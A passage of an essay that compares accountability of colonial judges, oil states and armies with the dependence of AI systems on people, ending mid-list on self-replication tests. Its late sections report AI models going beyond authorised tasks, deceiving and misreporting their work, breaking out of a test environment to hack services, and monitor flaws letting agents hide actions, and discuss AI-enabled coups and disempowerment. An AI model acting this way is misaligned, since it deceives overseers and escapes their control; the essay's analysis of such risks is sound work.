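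The town of Ipswich told its representative to support adequate salaries for judges and to try to free them from "undue Bias". But in its resolutions, printed in Historic Ipswich's *Reply by the Town of Ipswich to the Boston Pamphlet* (2023), the town added that while the Crown paid the governor, it could not think it safe to free the judges from annual grants, even if they held office during good behaviour. Ipswich seems to have reasoned that the Crown already had too much influence, and that the assembly should not give up any of its own.

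The Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *The Sting of Ministerial Displeasure* describes a compromise that the British government offered in June 1773. If the assembly established permanent and sufficient salaries for the judges, the king would stop paying them and let them serve during good behaviour. He would also let the province pay the governor again, as long as it paid at least £2,000 a year and kept his house in repair. In return, the new House would have to stop reviving its arguments against Parliament's authority. The assembly would also have to give up its yearly decision about the judges' pay, the control that Ipswich wanted to keep.

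No settlement followed. On 28 June, before a letter written that month could easily have crossed the Atlantic, the House resolved that the judges had a duty to say whose money they would take, according to *This House will impeach Peter Oliver, Esq* (2024) on the history blog Boston 1775. It renewed the demand the following February. Edmund Trowbridge, a judge in poor health, gave in first, and three others followed. In a letter included in the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *The Final Confrontation on the Judges' Salaries and the Death of Andrew Oliver*, Governor Hutchinson reported that one of them told him he had complied only because his family and property were "at the mercy of the populace".

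Chief Justice Peter Oliver refused to give up his salary from the king. He said he had taken it for a year and a half and thought it his duty to continue. The House asked for his removal. Hutchinson would not put the request to his Council, so the House voted articles of impeachment against Oliver in late February 1774. The charges rested entirely on his choice of salary, according to Boston 1775. Hutchinson called the process unconstitutional and ended the legislative session on 9 March. He kept Oliver in office, but jurors objected to serving under Oliver when the court next met, and popular anger kept him away from every later session, according to the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *The Impeachment of the Chief Justice*.

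Oliver had his commission and salary but could not hold court without jurors willing to serve under him. The four judges who gave up the king's money were no more independent than he was, since at least one of them acted out of fear. At each stage of the dispute, freeing the judges from one party exposed them more to another. An AI system could likewise operate without voters' support and still depend entirely on the company that runs it.

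The Declaration of Independence, reprinted in The Founders' Constitution, accuses George III of having made judges "dependent on his Will alone" for their tenure and for the amount and payment of their salaries. The colonists objected mainly to the king's sole control. Before 1776, few of them had objected to judges depending on an assembly for their pay.

### Hamilton on tenure and pay

The Constitution protected judges' pay from the legislature as well as the executive, which was more than the colonists had asked for. Alexander Hamilton defended this protection and judges' permanent tenure in two essays published on 28 May 1788.

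In *The Federalist 79*, Hamilton argues for protecting judges' pay because "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". Some state constitutions, including that of Massachusetts, had already promised judges permanent salaries, but he says that in some states the wording was loose enough for legislatures to evade. The federal rule against cutting judges' pay is more exact. Unlike the rule for presidents, it allows increases, because a judge may serve for decades, during which money can lose much of its value.

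The rule protecting judges' pay leaves Congress some influence. If prices rise by 3 percent a year and Congress does not raise salaries, a judge's salary loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. Judges who hope for an increase also have some reason to stay on good terms with Congress. But an increase or a freeze would normally apply to a whole class of judges, so Congress could not easily use it to punish one judge for a decision.

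In *The Federalist 78*, Hamilton bases his case for permanent tenure on the work he expects judges to do. The Constitution puts some laws beyond Congress's power, such as those that punish people for acts that were legal at the time. Somebody has to declare such laws void, and he assigns the task to the courts. He answers the objection that this would place judges above the legislature by arguing that the people are above both. The Constitution expresses the people's intentions and a statute only those of their agents, so a judge who follows the Constitution over a statute is obeying the people.

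On this view, a judge can serve the people without needing anything from them. Needing their votes might even make him serve them worse, because a majority may want its representatives to break the constitution. Hamilton thinks such moods usually pass but can cause "serious oppressions of the minor party" in the meantime. The people are also bound by the constitution until they formally change it, and a judge needs unusual courage to tell them so. Hamilton adds that legislators who expect the courts to object will moderate an unjust bill before passing it.

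Hamilton then considers who might reappoint judges if they served limited terms. If the president or the legislature did it, judges would be too eager to please that branch, and if the two did it together, judges would be afraid to offend either. If the people or their chosen electors did it, judges would be too ready "to consult popularity". He therefore concludes that judges should depend on nobody to keep their jobs. He also argues, on practical grounds, that a judge must master a large body of precedents, that few people have both the learning and the integrity, and that those who do will not give up a profitable legal practice for a temporary post.

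Hamilton's judges resemble the "will independent of the society" that Madison thought a precarious protection for minorities. Hamilton thinks their independence is safe because courts are weak. They control neither the army nor the budget, and they rely on the executive to carry out their rulings. He concedes that a court may occasionally oppress an individual, but thinks courts can threaten general liberty only by joining with another branch.

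Hamilton expected judges to unite with another branch of government if they depended on it. But in the sedition trials, many judges with secure tenure helped the administration because they agreed with it. Secure tenure lets a judge follow his own opinions, which helps the minority only if his opinions favour it or he is willing to set them aside.

### Brutus's objection

A week before No. 51 appeared, an Anti-Federalist writing in New York under the name Brutus complained in *Brutus XI* that the Constitution would make judges "totally independent, both of the people and the legislature". He developed the objection in *Brutus XV*, on 20 March 1788.

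Brutus accepted judges serving during good behaviour, so long as somebody could hold them responsible. English judges had secure tenure too, but the House of Lords could overturn their decisions. If Parliament disliked their interpretation of a law, it could pass another to explain what it had meant, and as far as Brutus knew, English judges had never set aside an act of Parliament as unconstitutional. The justices of the American Supreme Court, he wrote, would be "independent of the people, of the legislature, and of every power under heaven", and he expected people in that position to "soon feel themselves independent of heaven itself". No court would be above them, and no act of Congress could correct their reading of the Constitution. Congress could remove them for crimes but not for bad judgment or incompetence.

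Brutus also argues that Americans had copied an English remedy for a problem they didn't have. English kings held power for life and left it to their children, so they had a strong motive to enlarge it, and judges they could dismiss helped them do so. An American president serves four years. Brutus is right that the original reason for protecting judges had lost much of its force, but Hamilton had found a new one. After the 1780s he worried more about elected legislatures than about kings, and he wanted judges to be independent of those legislatures.

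Brutus would rather let the legislature decide what the Constitution means. If legislators interpreted their powers too broadly, voters could replace them at the next election, but voters could control the judges only "with a high hand and an outstretched arm", which seems to mean revolution. His solution relies entirely on Madison's primary control, dependence on the people, which had not protected creditors in Rhode Island.

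His criticism of the judges is stronger than his alternative. Hamilton says that judges obey the people's will as expressed in the Constitution, but judges also decide what the Constitution means, and no elected official can overrule them. The people can amend the Constitution, as they did in 1795 to reverse a decision that let citizens of one state sue another. But two thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention requested by the states, must propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states must ratify it, so a determined minority can usually block it.

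Brutus expected the justices to expand national power gradually. Most of their rulings would come in private lawsuits that the public did not follow, and each would become a precedent for the next, so a long series might exist before people heard of it. He thought this would end with the abolition of the state governments. It did not, but voters are still least likely to notice a slow change made through obscure cases, and they could not have removed the justices even if they had noticed.

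### Judges who do face elections

Many American states instead made judges stand for election, so Hamilton's prediction that such judges would consult popularity can be tested. Adams shared Hamilton's view, and in 1789 he called annually elected judges "an awful defect in any Constitution", according to the Massachusetts Historical Society.

The political scientists Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon tested it in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), using 22,095 criminal cases from Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Trial judges there serve ten-year terms and then ask voters to keep them. Huber and Gordon expected sentences to get harsher as that vote approached. Voters know little about most of a judge's work, but they may hear about a violent offender who got a light sentence, especially if he offends again. They seldom hear about someone who spent two years too long in prison. In the deterrence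 formula from earlier, leniency therefore raises a judge's chance of losing office far more than excessive severity does. A distant election matters little to a judge, so the pressure should increase towards the end of the term.

As Huber and Gordon expected, sentences became longer as the judge's election approached. They attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of additional imprisonment to this effect. Averaged over all the cases, that is between a month and a month and a half each.

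Even if voters wanted tougher sentences, the elections gave them those sentences only near the end of a judge's term. If the tougher sentences were right, judges had been too lenient for years, and if the earlier ones were right, some people stayed in prison longer because an election was near. Whichever sentence is correct, two people who commit the same crime have a claim to the same treatment, and a defendant can do little to defend that claim at the polls.

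A later study by Gordon and Huber, *The Effect of Electoral Competitiveness on Incumbent Behavior* (2007), compared judges in Kansas. In 14 of the state's judicial districts, judges ran as party candidates and could face an opponent, while in the other 17 voters only decided whether to keep the sitting judge. Judges who could face an opponent gave harsher sentences, and further tests suggested that the threat of competition caused this, not that voters in those districts chose harsher judges. The threat of losing office therefore influences judges as it does governors, but a judge's job includes protecting people whom most voters dislike.

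Neither study proves that life tenure is the best alternative. A single long, nonrenewable term would also free judges from facing another election, and it would let elected officials fill the seat more often. But the studies do support Hamilton's narrower claim that judges who need voters' approval will sometimes adjust their decisions to get it.

### What still binds a judge with life tenure

A federal judge who does not fear the voters still faces some limits:

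- **Selection.** The president and Senate can look for someone who would judge fairly without a threat, but if they misjudge him they may have to live with the mistake for decades.
- **Impeachment.** Hamilton calls this the only form of responsibility that is compatible with judicial independence. It covers misconduct, and he opposed adding a power to remove judges for inability because he expected parties to abuse it. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Appealing to the Judge's Better Angels*, attempts to remove judges for their decisions, as with Samuel Chase, have failed. Impeachment may deter bribery, then, but does little about bad rulings.
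- **Appeal.** Higher courts can reverse a trial judge's decision, though they leave his job and salary alone. This answers Brutus for most federal judges, but not for the Supreme Court.
- **Professional reputation.** Judges usually explain their important decisions in writing, and other judges and lawyers read the explanations. A judge who wants their respect, or a promotion, has a reason to argue carefully. The respect of one's profession can also reward its shared prejudices.
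- **A narrow task.** Courts decide disputes that other people bring to them, and Hamilton expected "strict rules and precedents" to limit their discretion. Congress can narrow the task further by restricting the cases that federal courts may hear. Brutus thought that a power to interpret the Constitution by its spirit would make the task much wider than it looked.

These limits are weakest for Supreme Court justices. A trial judge can expect higher courts to review his work and may hope to join one of them. A justice has no higher court to reverse him and seldom hopes for another job, yet his decisions affect far more people. He is limited largely by his character, his colleagues' votes and his concern for what other people think of him.

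## Rulers who need fewer taxpayers and soldiers, from oil states to automated government

Hamilton thought it was safe to free judges from the voters because courts control neither the army nor the budget. The officials who do control them have usually had to get soldiers and money from the people they govern. Even an unelected king has to collect taxes and find men who will obey him, and his subjects can make both difficult. The same needs help make election results binding, since a president who loses and refuses to leave must still pay people and get them to follow his orders.

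### Income without taxpayers

Some governments already need much less of their people's money because they sell oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if most of its government's income does not come from the population's work. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, cites a stricter definition by Hazem Beblawi, in which the income comes from foreigners, goes directly to the state, and is produced by only a few people. Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and four other states in the Middle East and North Africa.

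The theory of the rentier state builds on an argument by historians of England and France that people demanded a say in government when their kings tried to tax them. A ruler with oil can leave his subjects untaxed, which gives them less reason to demand a say. He can also buy off possible opponents with jobs and favours, or spend money to keep businesses and civic groups from becoming independent of the state. If that fails, he can pay for more policing.

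Ross collects several case studies that fit. Jill Crystal found that the governments of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil. Jordan had relied on foreign aid and on money that Jordanians abroad sent home, and Laurie Brand argued that when both fell in the 1980s, pressure for political representation grew. But John Waterbury saw little sign of a bargain over taxes in the Middle East. He wrote that heavy taxation had caused revolts there but had not led to pressure for democracy.

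Case studies from the Middle East cannot settle whether oil makes governments less democratic, because nearly all the region's governments were authoritarian, with or without oil. Ross therefore compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured each country's reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He then tested whether greater reliance on oil predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for the country's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

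Oil did predict a lower score, by about 0.035 points for each percentage point of GDP that came from fuel exports. In Nigeria and Kuwait, fuel exports were about 45 percent of GDP, which implies a loss of roughly 1.5 points. Minerals such as copper had a similar effect, while food and other farm exports did not. The theory predicts this difference, because farming employs many people and the income usually goes to them or their employers before the state can tax it.

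Ross had less success in showing how oil hinders democracy. When he added the share of revenue that came from taxes on people and companies, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. Adding government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and adding military spending by 6 percent. Most of the effect remained unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years, so if people do respond to a tax rise by demanding a say in government, they do it quickly. These results are rather weak support for the idea that paying taxes gives people a hold over their rulers.

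### The dispute over oil and democracy

Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and one of those other differences might explain why it is less democratic. Statisticians can reduce this problem by comparing each country with its own past, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same in that country. Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that his oil result was no longer statistically significant.

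Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on that comparison and extended the data back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. They also looked one by one at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of them and to rise in 19.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They argued that most of those two centuries can't show how oil affects democracy, because no country produced even $100 worth per inhabitant (in 2007 dollars) until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. They also objected that looking only at resource-rich countries leaves out the comparison with countries without oil, which democratized much more after the mid-1970s than oil states did, although oil states also became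 somewhat more democratic.

Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as those without. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking control of oil profits. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, but governments then nationalised the industry or forced new contracts on the companies. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

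When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, their statistical result also changed, even when they compared countries with their own past. But the size of the effect depends on which year they chose for the break. If an oil producer earned an extra $2,618 per inhabitant, its democracy score would fall over five years by 1 point out of 100 with a break in 1980, or by 4.7 points with a break in 1984. They also admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. Still, the timing makes sense, because oil doesn't help a dictator if somebody else gets the money.

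Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) support this explanation in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*. They blame much of the disagreement among researchers on poor records of government revenue. Using better records, they found a large effect under many statistical methods. The effect came from what governments collected rather than from what a country's resources earned.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found a negative association worldwide that varied a good deal by region. In Latin America the association may even be positive. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries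 have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. That claim is narrower than the claim that oil makes countries undemocratic, and it is the more reliable one, since Andersen and Ross themselves say that oil income has no average effect on countries that are already democracies.

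Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not weaken. According to VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil*, the country had been a full democracy long before it found oil. The law made the oil and gas the common property of the Norwegian people before production began, and the state has since taken about 80 percent of the profits above normal returns. Most of that money goes into a fund that the central bank manages with some independence from politicians, and the government uses only a small part for current spending.

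The last rule probably matters most for dependence on the people. Norway's government could have used the oil money to stop taxing its citizens, but it put most of the money where it could not easily spend it, so it still needs taxpayers. Norway was also an easier case than Kuwait, because its fuel exports were about 13 percent of GDP in 1995. On Ross's estimate, exports of that size would lower its democracy score by less than half a point. *Avoiding the resource curse?*, a study of Norwegian resource policy since 1900, concludes that the country still relies so much on oil and gas that it is hard to say whether it has escaped the curse.

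Other evidence also suggests that a country's institutions and politics before oil matter. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs that oil harms democracy when they did not account for existing institutions that promote democracy. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, reports that politics in Guyana, a more recent producer, have changed little so far since its large oil discoveries.

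### Madison's count of soldiers

A ruler with plenty of money still has to find people willing to use force for him. Madison discussed this in *The Federalist 46*, published in January 1788, a week before No. 51. Opponents of the Constitution feared that the national government would raise an army to crush the states. Madison thought this far-fetched, because voters would have to keep electing traitors for years while the army grew. But he supposed that it happened and compared the number of soldiers on each side.

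According to the best estimate Madison knew, no country could keep more than one hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of the people able to bear arms, in a standing army. For the United States, that meant at most 25,000 or 30,000 men. A militia of "near half a million of citizens with arms in their hands", under officers chosen from among themselves, would outnumber them by roughly 17 to 20 to one. Madison doubted that an army so outnumbered could ever win, and reminded his readers that Americans had recently beaten British regulars.

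He did not rely on numbers and guns alone. The state governments would organise the resistance and appoint the officers, and the people trusted them. Madison thought that European kings were afraid to arm their subjects, but that arms would be much more dangerous to a king if his subjects also had local governments of their own choosing. (The half million did not include enslaved people, and southern militias helped to keep them enslaved.)

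Madison's count depends on a limit to the size of an army, which is partly economic because other people have to feed every soldier. The count also treats one regular soldier as roughly equal to one militiaman. If better weapons made each of 25,000 regulars a match for 20 militiamen, the two sides would be even. Tanks and aircraft gave armies a large advantage well before anyone worried about AI, so numbers protect people much less than they did in 1788. A modern army could probably defeat most crowds if its soldiers were willing to try.

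### Paying the army for two years at a time

The Constitution's two-year limit on army funding addresses the same danger. The English had learned to fear a king with his own troops when James II kept an army in peacetime without Parliament's approval. In *The Federalist 26*, Hamilton explains that the limit will force Congress to debate at least every two years whether the country should have an army, and to vote on it where constituents can see. A plot to build up a dangerous force would take years, and would have to survive the election of a new House every two years.

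This gives the people's representatives a hold over soldiers similar to the one the Massachusetts assembly had over its judges until the Crown began to pay them. It works because soldiers want to be paid regularly. But the government can pay for weapons once and use them for decades. In 1904 the solicitor general, Henry Hoyt, advised that the two-year limit applies to money to raise and support an army in the strict sense, not to money for its equipment. On that reading, Congress could approve ten years of funding for military machines at once. Machines need fuel and repairs, so the legislature would keep some control over a force made up mostly of them, but that control would be weaker and slower than the power to stop soldiers' wages.

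### When soldiers refuse

Soldiers can also disobey while they are still being paid. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. About 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. They argue that defections in the security forces are an important reason for the difference. Soldiers under fire have good reason to stay with their unit, whereas soldiers facing an unarmed crowd may have friends or relatives in it and may expect to live among these people afterwards.

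The causal claim needs some caution, because soldiers prefer not to defect to the losing side. If they abandon rulers who were about to fall anyway, defections will correlate with success without causing much of it. But a ruler who depends on soldiers to stay in power cannot ignore what they expect to happen, including what they expect other soldiers to do.

One officer's refusal delays a government only until it finds someone else to carry out the order. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. The leadership removed him, later imprisoned him, and sent the army in without him.

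Rulers can also recruit soldiers who are less likely to refuse orders. Sharon Nepstad's *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013) compares the 2011 uprisings in Egypt, Bahrain and Syria. Egypt's army would not fire on the crowds to save President Hosni Mubarak, but Bahrain's forces stayed loyal to the king. Bahrain's royal family is Sunni and its population is mostly Shia. Its security forces were overwhelmingly Sunni and included many men recruited abroad. Bahrain was also one of the three most oil-reliant states on Ross's list. A ruler with oil money still needs people to carry out orders, but can use the money to hire people who have few ties to the protesters.

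### Replacing the taxpayer and the soldier together

AI might let a government do without both its taxpayers and its soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general version of this argument. People control states deliberately, for instance by voting, but states also respond to people because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate control, and that we underrate it because we have never seen a state without it. As AI systems take over people's work, states need people less, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks.

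In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI systems did most of the work, that share would fall, and the government would collect most of its taxes from AI companies and their owners. It would have less reason to pay for schools or care whether its citizens could earn a living.

How much would be left to collect from workers? Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. The most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of GDP, is

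(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, including AI systems, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. If ε is 0.5 and α is 0.4, roughly its current level, taxes on work could raise at most 46 percent of GDP. With the same ε and α at 0.9, they could raise less than 10 percent, and no government could fund itself by taxing wages.

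A similar argument applies to soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot treat its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both restraints. Surveillance could detect protests before they grew, so the government might never have to order anyone to fire.

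The third example is law. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply a rule, and citizens can argue with them. AI systems could come to draft laws, interpret them and decide cases, perhaps making the law so complicated that people need another AI system to understand it. Legislators might keep voting with little idea of what effects their laws have.

This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it, because a state that keeps human soldiers and clerks may fall behind rivals that don't, and machines may be cheaper. Machines also appeal to rulers because, if the rulers really control them, they don't take bribes, build up their own following or object on grounds of conscience. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't measure how fast any of this is happening. Its argument is a chain of plausible incentives, though governments already respond to each of them.

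The main argument of *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) is a comparison between AI and oil. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that earn their money from AI to lose interest in investing in people, as some oil states have. Their remedies include building AI that makes workers more useful, spreading control of AI widely, and strengthening democratic institutions while ordinary people still have some economic power.

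Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) worry about something faster. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, they argue that seizing power has always required the help of many people, and that AI could do the work of those people. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey him personally. Someone involved in building a system might hide a loyalty in it that testing fails to find. Or a few people at a company or in a government might keep the most capable systems for themselves. In all these cases humans still rule, and the systems do what some of them want. (AI systems that act for themselves raise further problems.)

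### How far the comparison with oil goes

The evidence on oil supports these arguments less directly than the word "curse" implies, because it mostly concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, while Kulveit and colleagues and the other writers worry mainly about democracies. Ross also found that oil does less harm in richer countries. In his model, when a country of 20 million people begins to export $10 billion of oil a year, its democracy score falls by 0.93 points if its income was $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if its income was $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. If AI revenue worked just like oil revenue, rich democracies would have little to fear from it.

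AI also differs from oil in who gets the money. Oil seems to have strengthened dictators only after their governments took the profits from foreign companies. AI companies still keep most of what AI earns, and Irwin and colleagues expect the immediate danger to be that governments run short of money. International companies can move their software and patents, on paper, to countries with low taxes. A government short of money would depend on a few companies that could threaten to take their profits elsewhere, and voters might have to compete with those companies for its attention.

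Irwin and colleagues propose a sales tax on the use of AI models. They want governments to pass it soon, before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could add to the problem they fear, because it would give governments income that doesn't come from citizens' work. But it would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to make something else. As long as those consumers are people, the revenue will depend on people having money to spend, whereas an oil exporter sells to foreigners and doesn't need its own citizens to be able to afford anything.

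The comparison with oil states is probably too reassuring in one respect. Oil states still need human soldiers, police officers, clerks and engineers, even if some come from abroad. They also spend a lot to keep their populations quiet, which they wouldn't do if they didn't fear unrest. The ruler's need for order therefore gives people a claim on him, which limits the harm done by the lack of a tax bargain. A ruler with automated security forces could stop paying to keep people quiet. No oil state has had such forces, so we can't learn from studies of oil states how a ruler who had them would behave.

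### Votes without economic weight

Voters may be able to restrain their representatives even if the government doesn't need them as taxpayers or soldiers. The deterrence formula compares what a representative gains from abuse with the future terms he might lose, and neither depends on whether voters pay taxes or could fight in an army. Pensioners, for example, pay little tax on wages and are mostly too old to fight, but politicians still try hard to win their votes.

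The history of Black southerners also supports this reply. Landowners' need for their labour had protected Black schools only a little. State money followed once Black southerners could vote again, although their economic position had not suddenly improved. If people had to choose, they would be better off able to dismiss their rulers than useful to them.

But voters can remove an official only if he leaves when he loses. Losing officials usually do, partly because other officials and soldiers would stop obeying one who stayed. With enough loyal machines, a president might be able to stay without their obedience. Kulveit and colleagues make the milder point that a state loses less by taking away civil liberties when it needs little from the people who lose them. Such a state could keep holding elections but make criticism riskier, as Congress did with the Sedition Act of 1798, and AI would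 give it a far better chance of silencing all its critics.

How worrying this is depends on what a government automates first, and elections seem to be in more danger if it starts with soldiers than if it starts with taxpayers. If a democracy automated its economy first and kept human soldiers and officials, it would still have people who could enforce the result of an election. If it automated its security forces first, it would lose those people, and its citizens, who would still be paying most of the taxes, could put pressure on the government only by refusing to work or pay.

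### Revenue that the law gives to the people

A legislature could also decide in advance that income from AI belongs to everyone, as Norway did with its oil. If each citizen received a share by law, people could live well without working, and they would have a strong common interest in voting to protect the payments.

Kulveit and colleagues think an AI dividend would move the problem without solving it. People who once supported the state through their taxes would depend on it for their income, which would give the state power over them and leave fewer checks on its behaviour. They are right that receiving a payment does not give citizens power, because they would still have nothing to withhold from the state. The Massachusetts colonists were in the same position when duties on their trade paid the judges.

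Norway's politicians could change the rules on oil money but have largely kept to them, under voters who already knew how to remove a government. This is evidence that a democracy can limit its own use of new oil revenue. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a government also stops needing its people as soldiers and officials, because Norway's government has always needed them.

### Machines that refuse

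If AI systems take over the jobs of soldiers and officials, they might also refuse some orders, as soldiers and officials sometimes do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training systems to follow the law and to reject any order that would help with a coup. Anthropic adopted a similar idea for its AI model Claude in a document it calls Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. According to the document, people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, which has been a natural check on them. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such a power grab requires and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic gives the order, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

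Copies of one AI model would be more likely than human soldiers to all obey an order or all refuse it. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the rest. About 100 will refuse, and some almost certainly will. If they are replaced with 1,000 copies of one AI model that has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the copies may well all decide the same way, because they have had the same training. In that case, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them refuses. Real soldiers are not independent either, since they watch one another, but they differ in background and conscience far more than copies do. The copies' uniformity could also work against a ruler. If the model refused, he would lose the whole force at once, and unless he had a second model, he could not send in another unit as China's leaders did in 1989.

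A ruler might well have an AI system that would not refuse his orders. A government can buy from a company with different rules or build its own system, and Anthropic says that it trains some specialised models that its constitution does not fully cover. Whoever controls the training can also remove the refusal. China's leaders could dismiss General Xu but could not change his conscience, and the next general they asked might also have refused. Training determines what an AI system will refuse to do, so this check is only as safe as the people and procedures that control the training. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want outsiders to test systems for hidden loyalties, and want several institutions, not one leader's office, to have access to the most capable systems.

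It is also hard to say which orders a machine should refuse. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd has an easier decision than an official who must judge whether a disputed emergency decree is lawful. If AI systems refuse too readily, an elected government may be unable to carry out lawful policies that they have misjudged. If they refuse only in flagrant cases, a careful ruler will proceed by small steps that each look legal. People face the same difficulty, but they disagree about where to draw the line, and a ruler has to persuade or replace many of them.

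## AI systems in 2026 and who can replace, fund or stop them

AI systems are not elected or paid a salary, but they all depend on people. A company decides whether to run a system, customers and investors pay for the computers it runs on, and workers supply those computers with electricity and parts. In principle, an AI system depends on people more than any president does, because its developer can withdraw it for any reason, even in the middle of a task, without waiting for an election.

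### Choosing and withdrawing models

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used this power in September 2026 when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved in that it was less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh persistence against restraint, and a company that sells automated work has commercial reasons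 to want persistence.

In Fearon's terms this was selection, since OpenAI examined a candidate and declined to appoint it. Developers can select far more carefully than voters, because they can test the same model in thousands of invented situations and retrain it if they dislike the results. But as with governors, a candidate who behaves well only during the test looks like a good one.

OpenAI had also stopped some of its training that summer. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the measures that followed. The company immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises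 tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so the pause probably hurt OpenAI's research more than its sales.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model meant to train offline got round a restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but according to Mint the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. OpenAI had announced in August that after its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Either this alert was not in that category, or staff acted more slowly than the rule required. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models. It resumed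 on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI could stop its models, and did so more than once, but it had to notice a problem first. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

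### Money, machines and labour

Computing power is scarce enough that companies ration it. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for its Astra model. A company's models need the same chips, and the company decides which models get any.

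AI systems depend on customers and investors for money, much as Massachusetts judges on Crown salaries depended on the Crown. These funders want some of the same things as the public, but not all of them. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, the company warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Investors may therefore withhold money from a developer for being too careful as well as for being careless. Customers will stop paying for a model that damages their own business, but they have less reason to drop one that damages somebody else's.

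Customers have even less control over the system itself. A judge who lost his salary bore the loss himself, but if subscribers leave, the company loses money, and the model is affected only if the company responds by retraining or replacing it.

All these systems also depend on the people who design and manufacture the chips, build and repair the data centres, and run the power stations. At present no AI system could do without that labour, so in principle the workers could shut down every AI system by refusing to work. But they would have to act together across several countries, and many of them would also be cutting off electricity to hospitals and homes. Such a refusal would be about as hard to organise as a general strike.

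An AI system might escape its developer's control without escaping its need for machines, if it could copy itself onto computers that someone else maintains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the skills this would take. RepliBench, the set of tests it published in April 2025, covers four of them:

- obtaining money and computing power;
- copying out the model's own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
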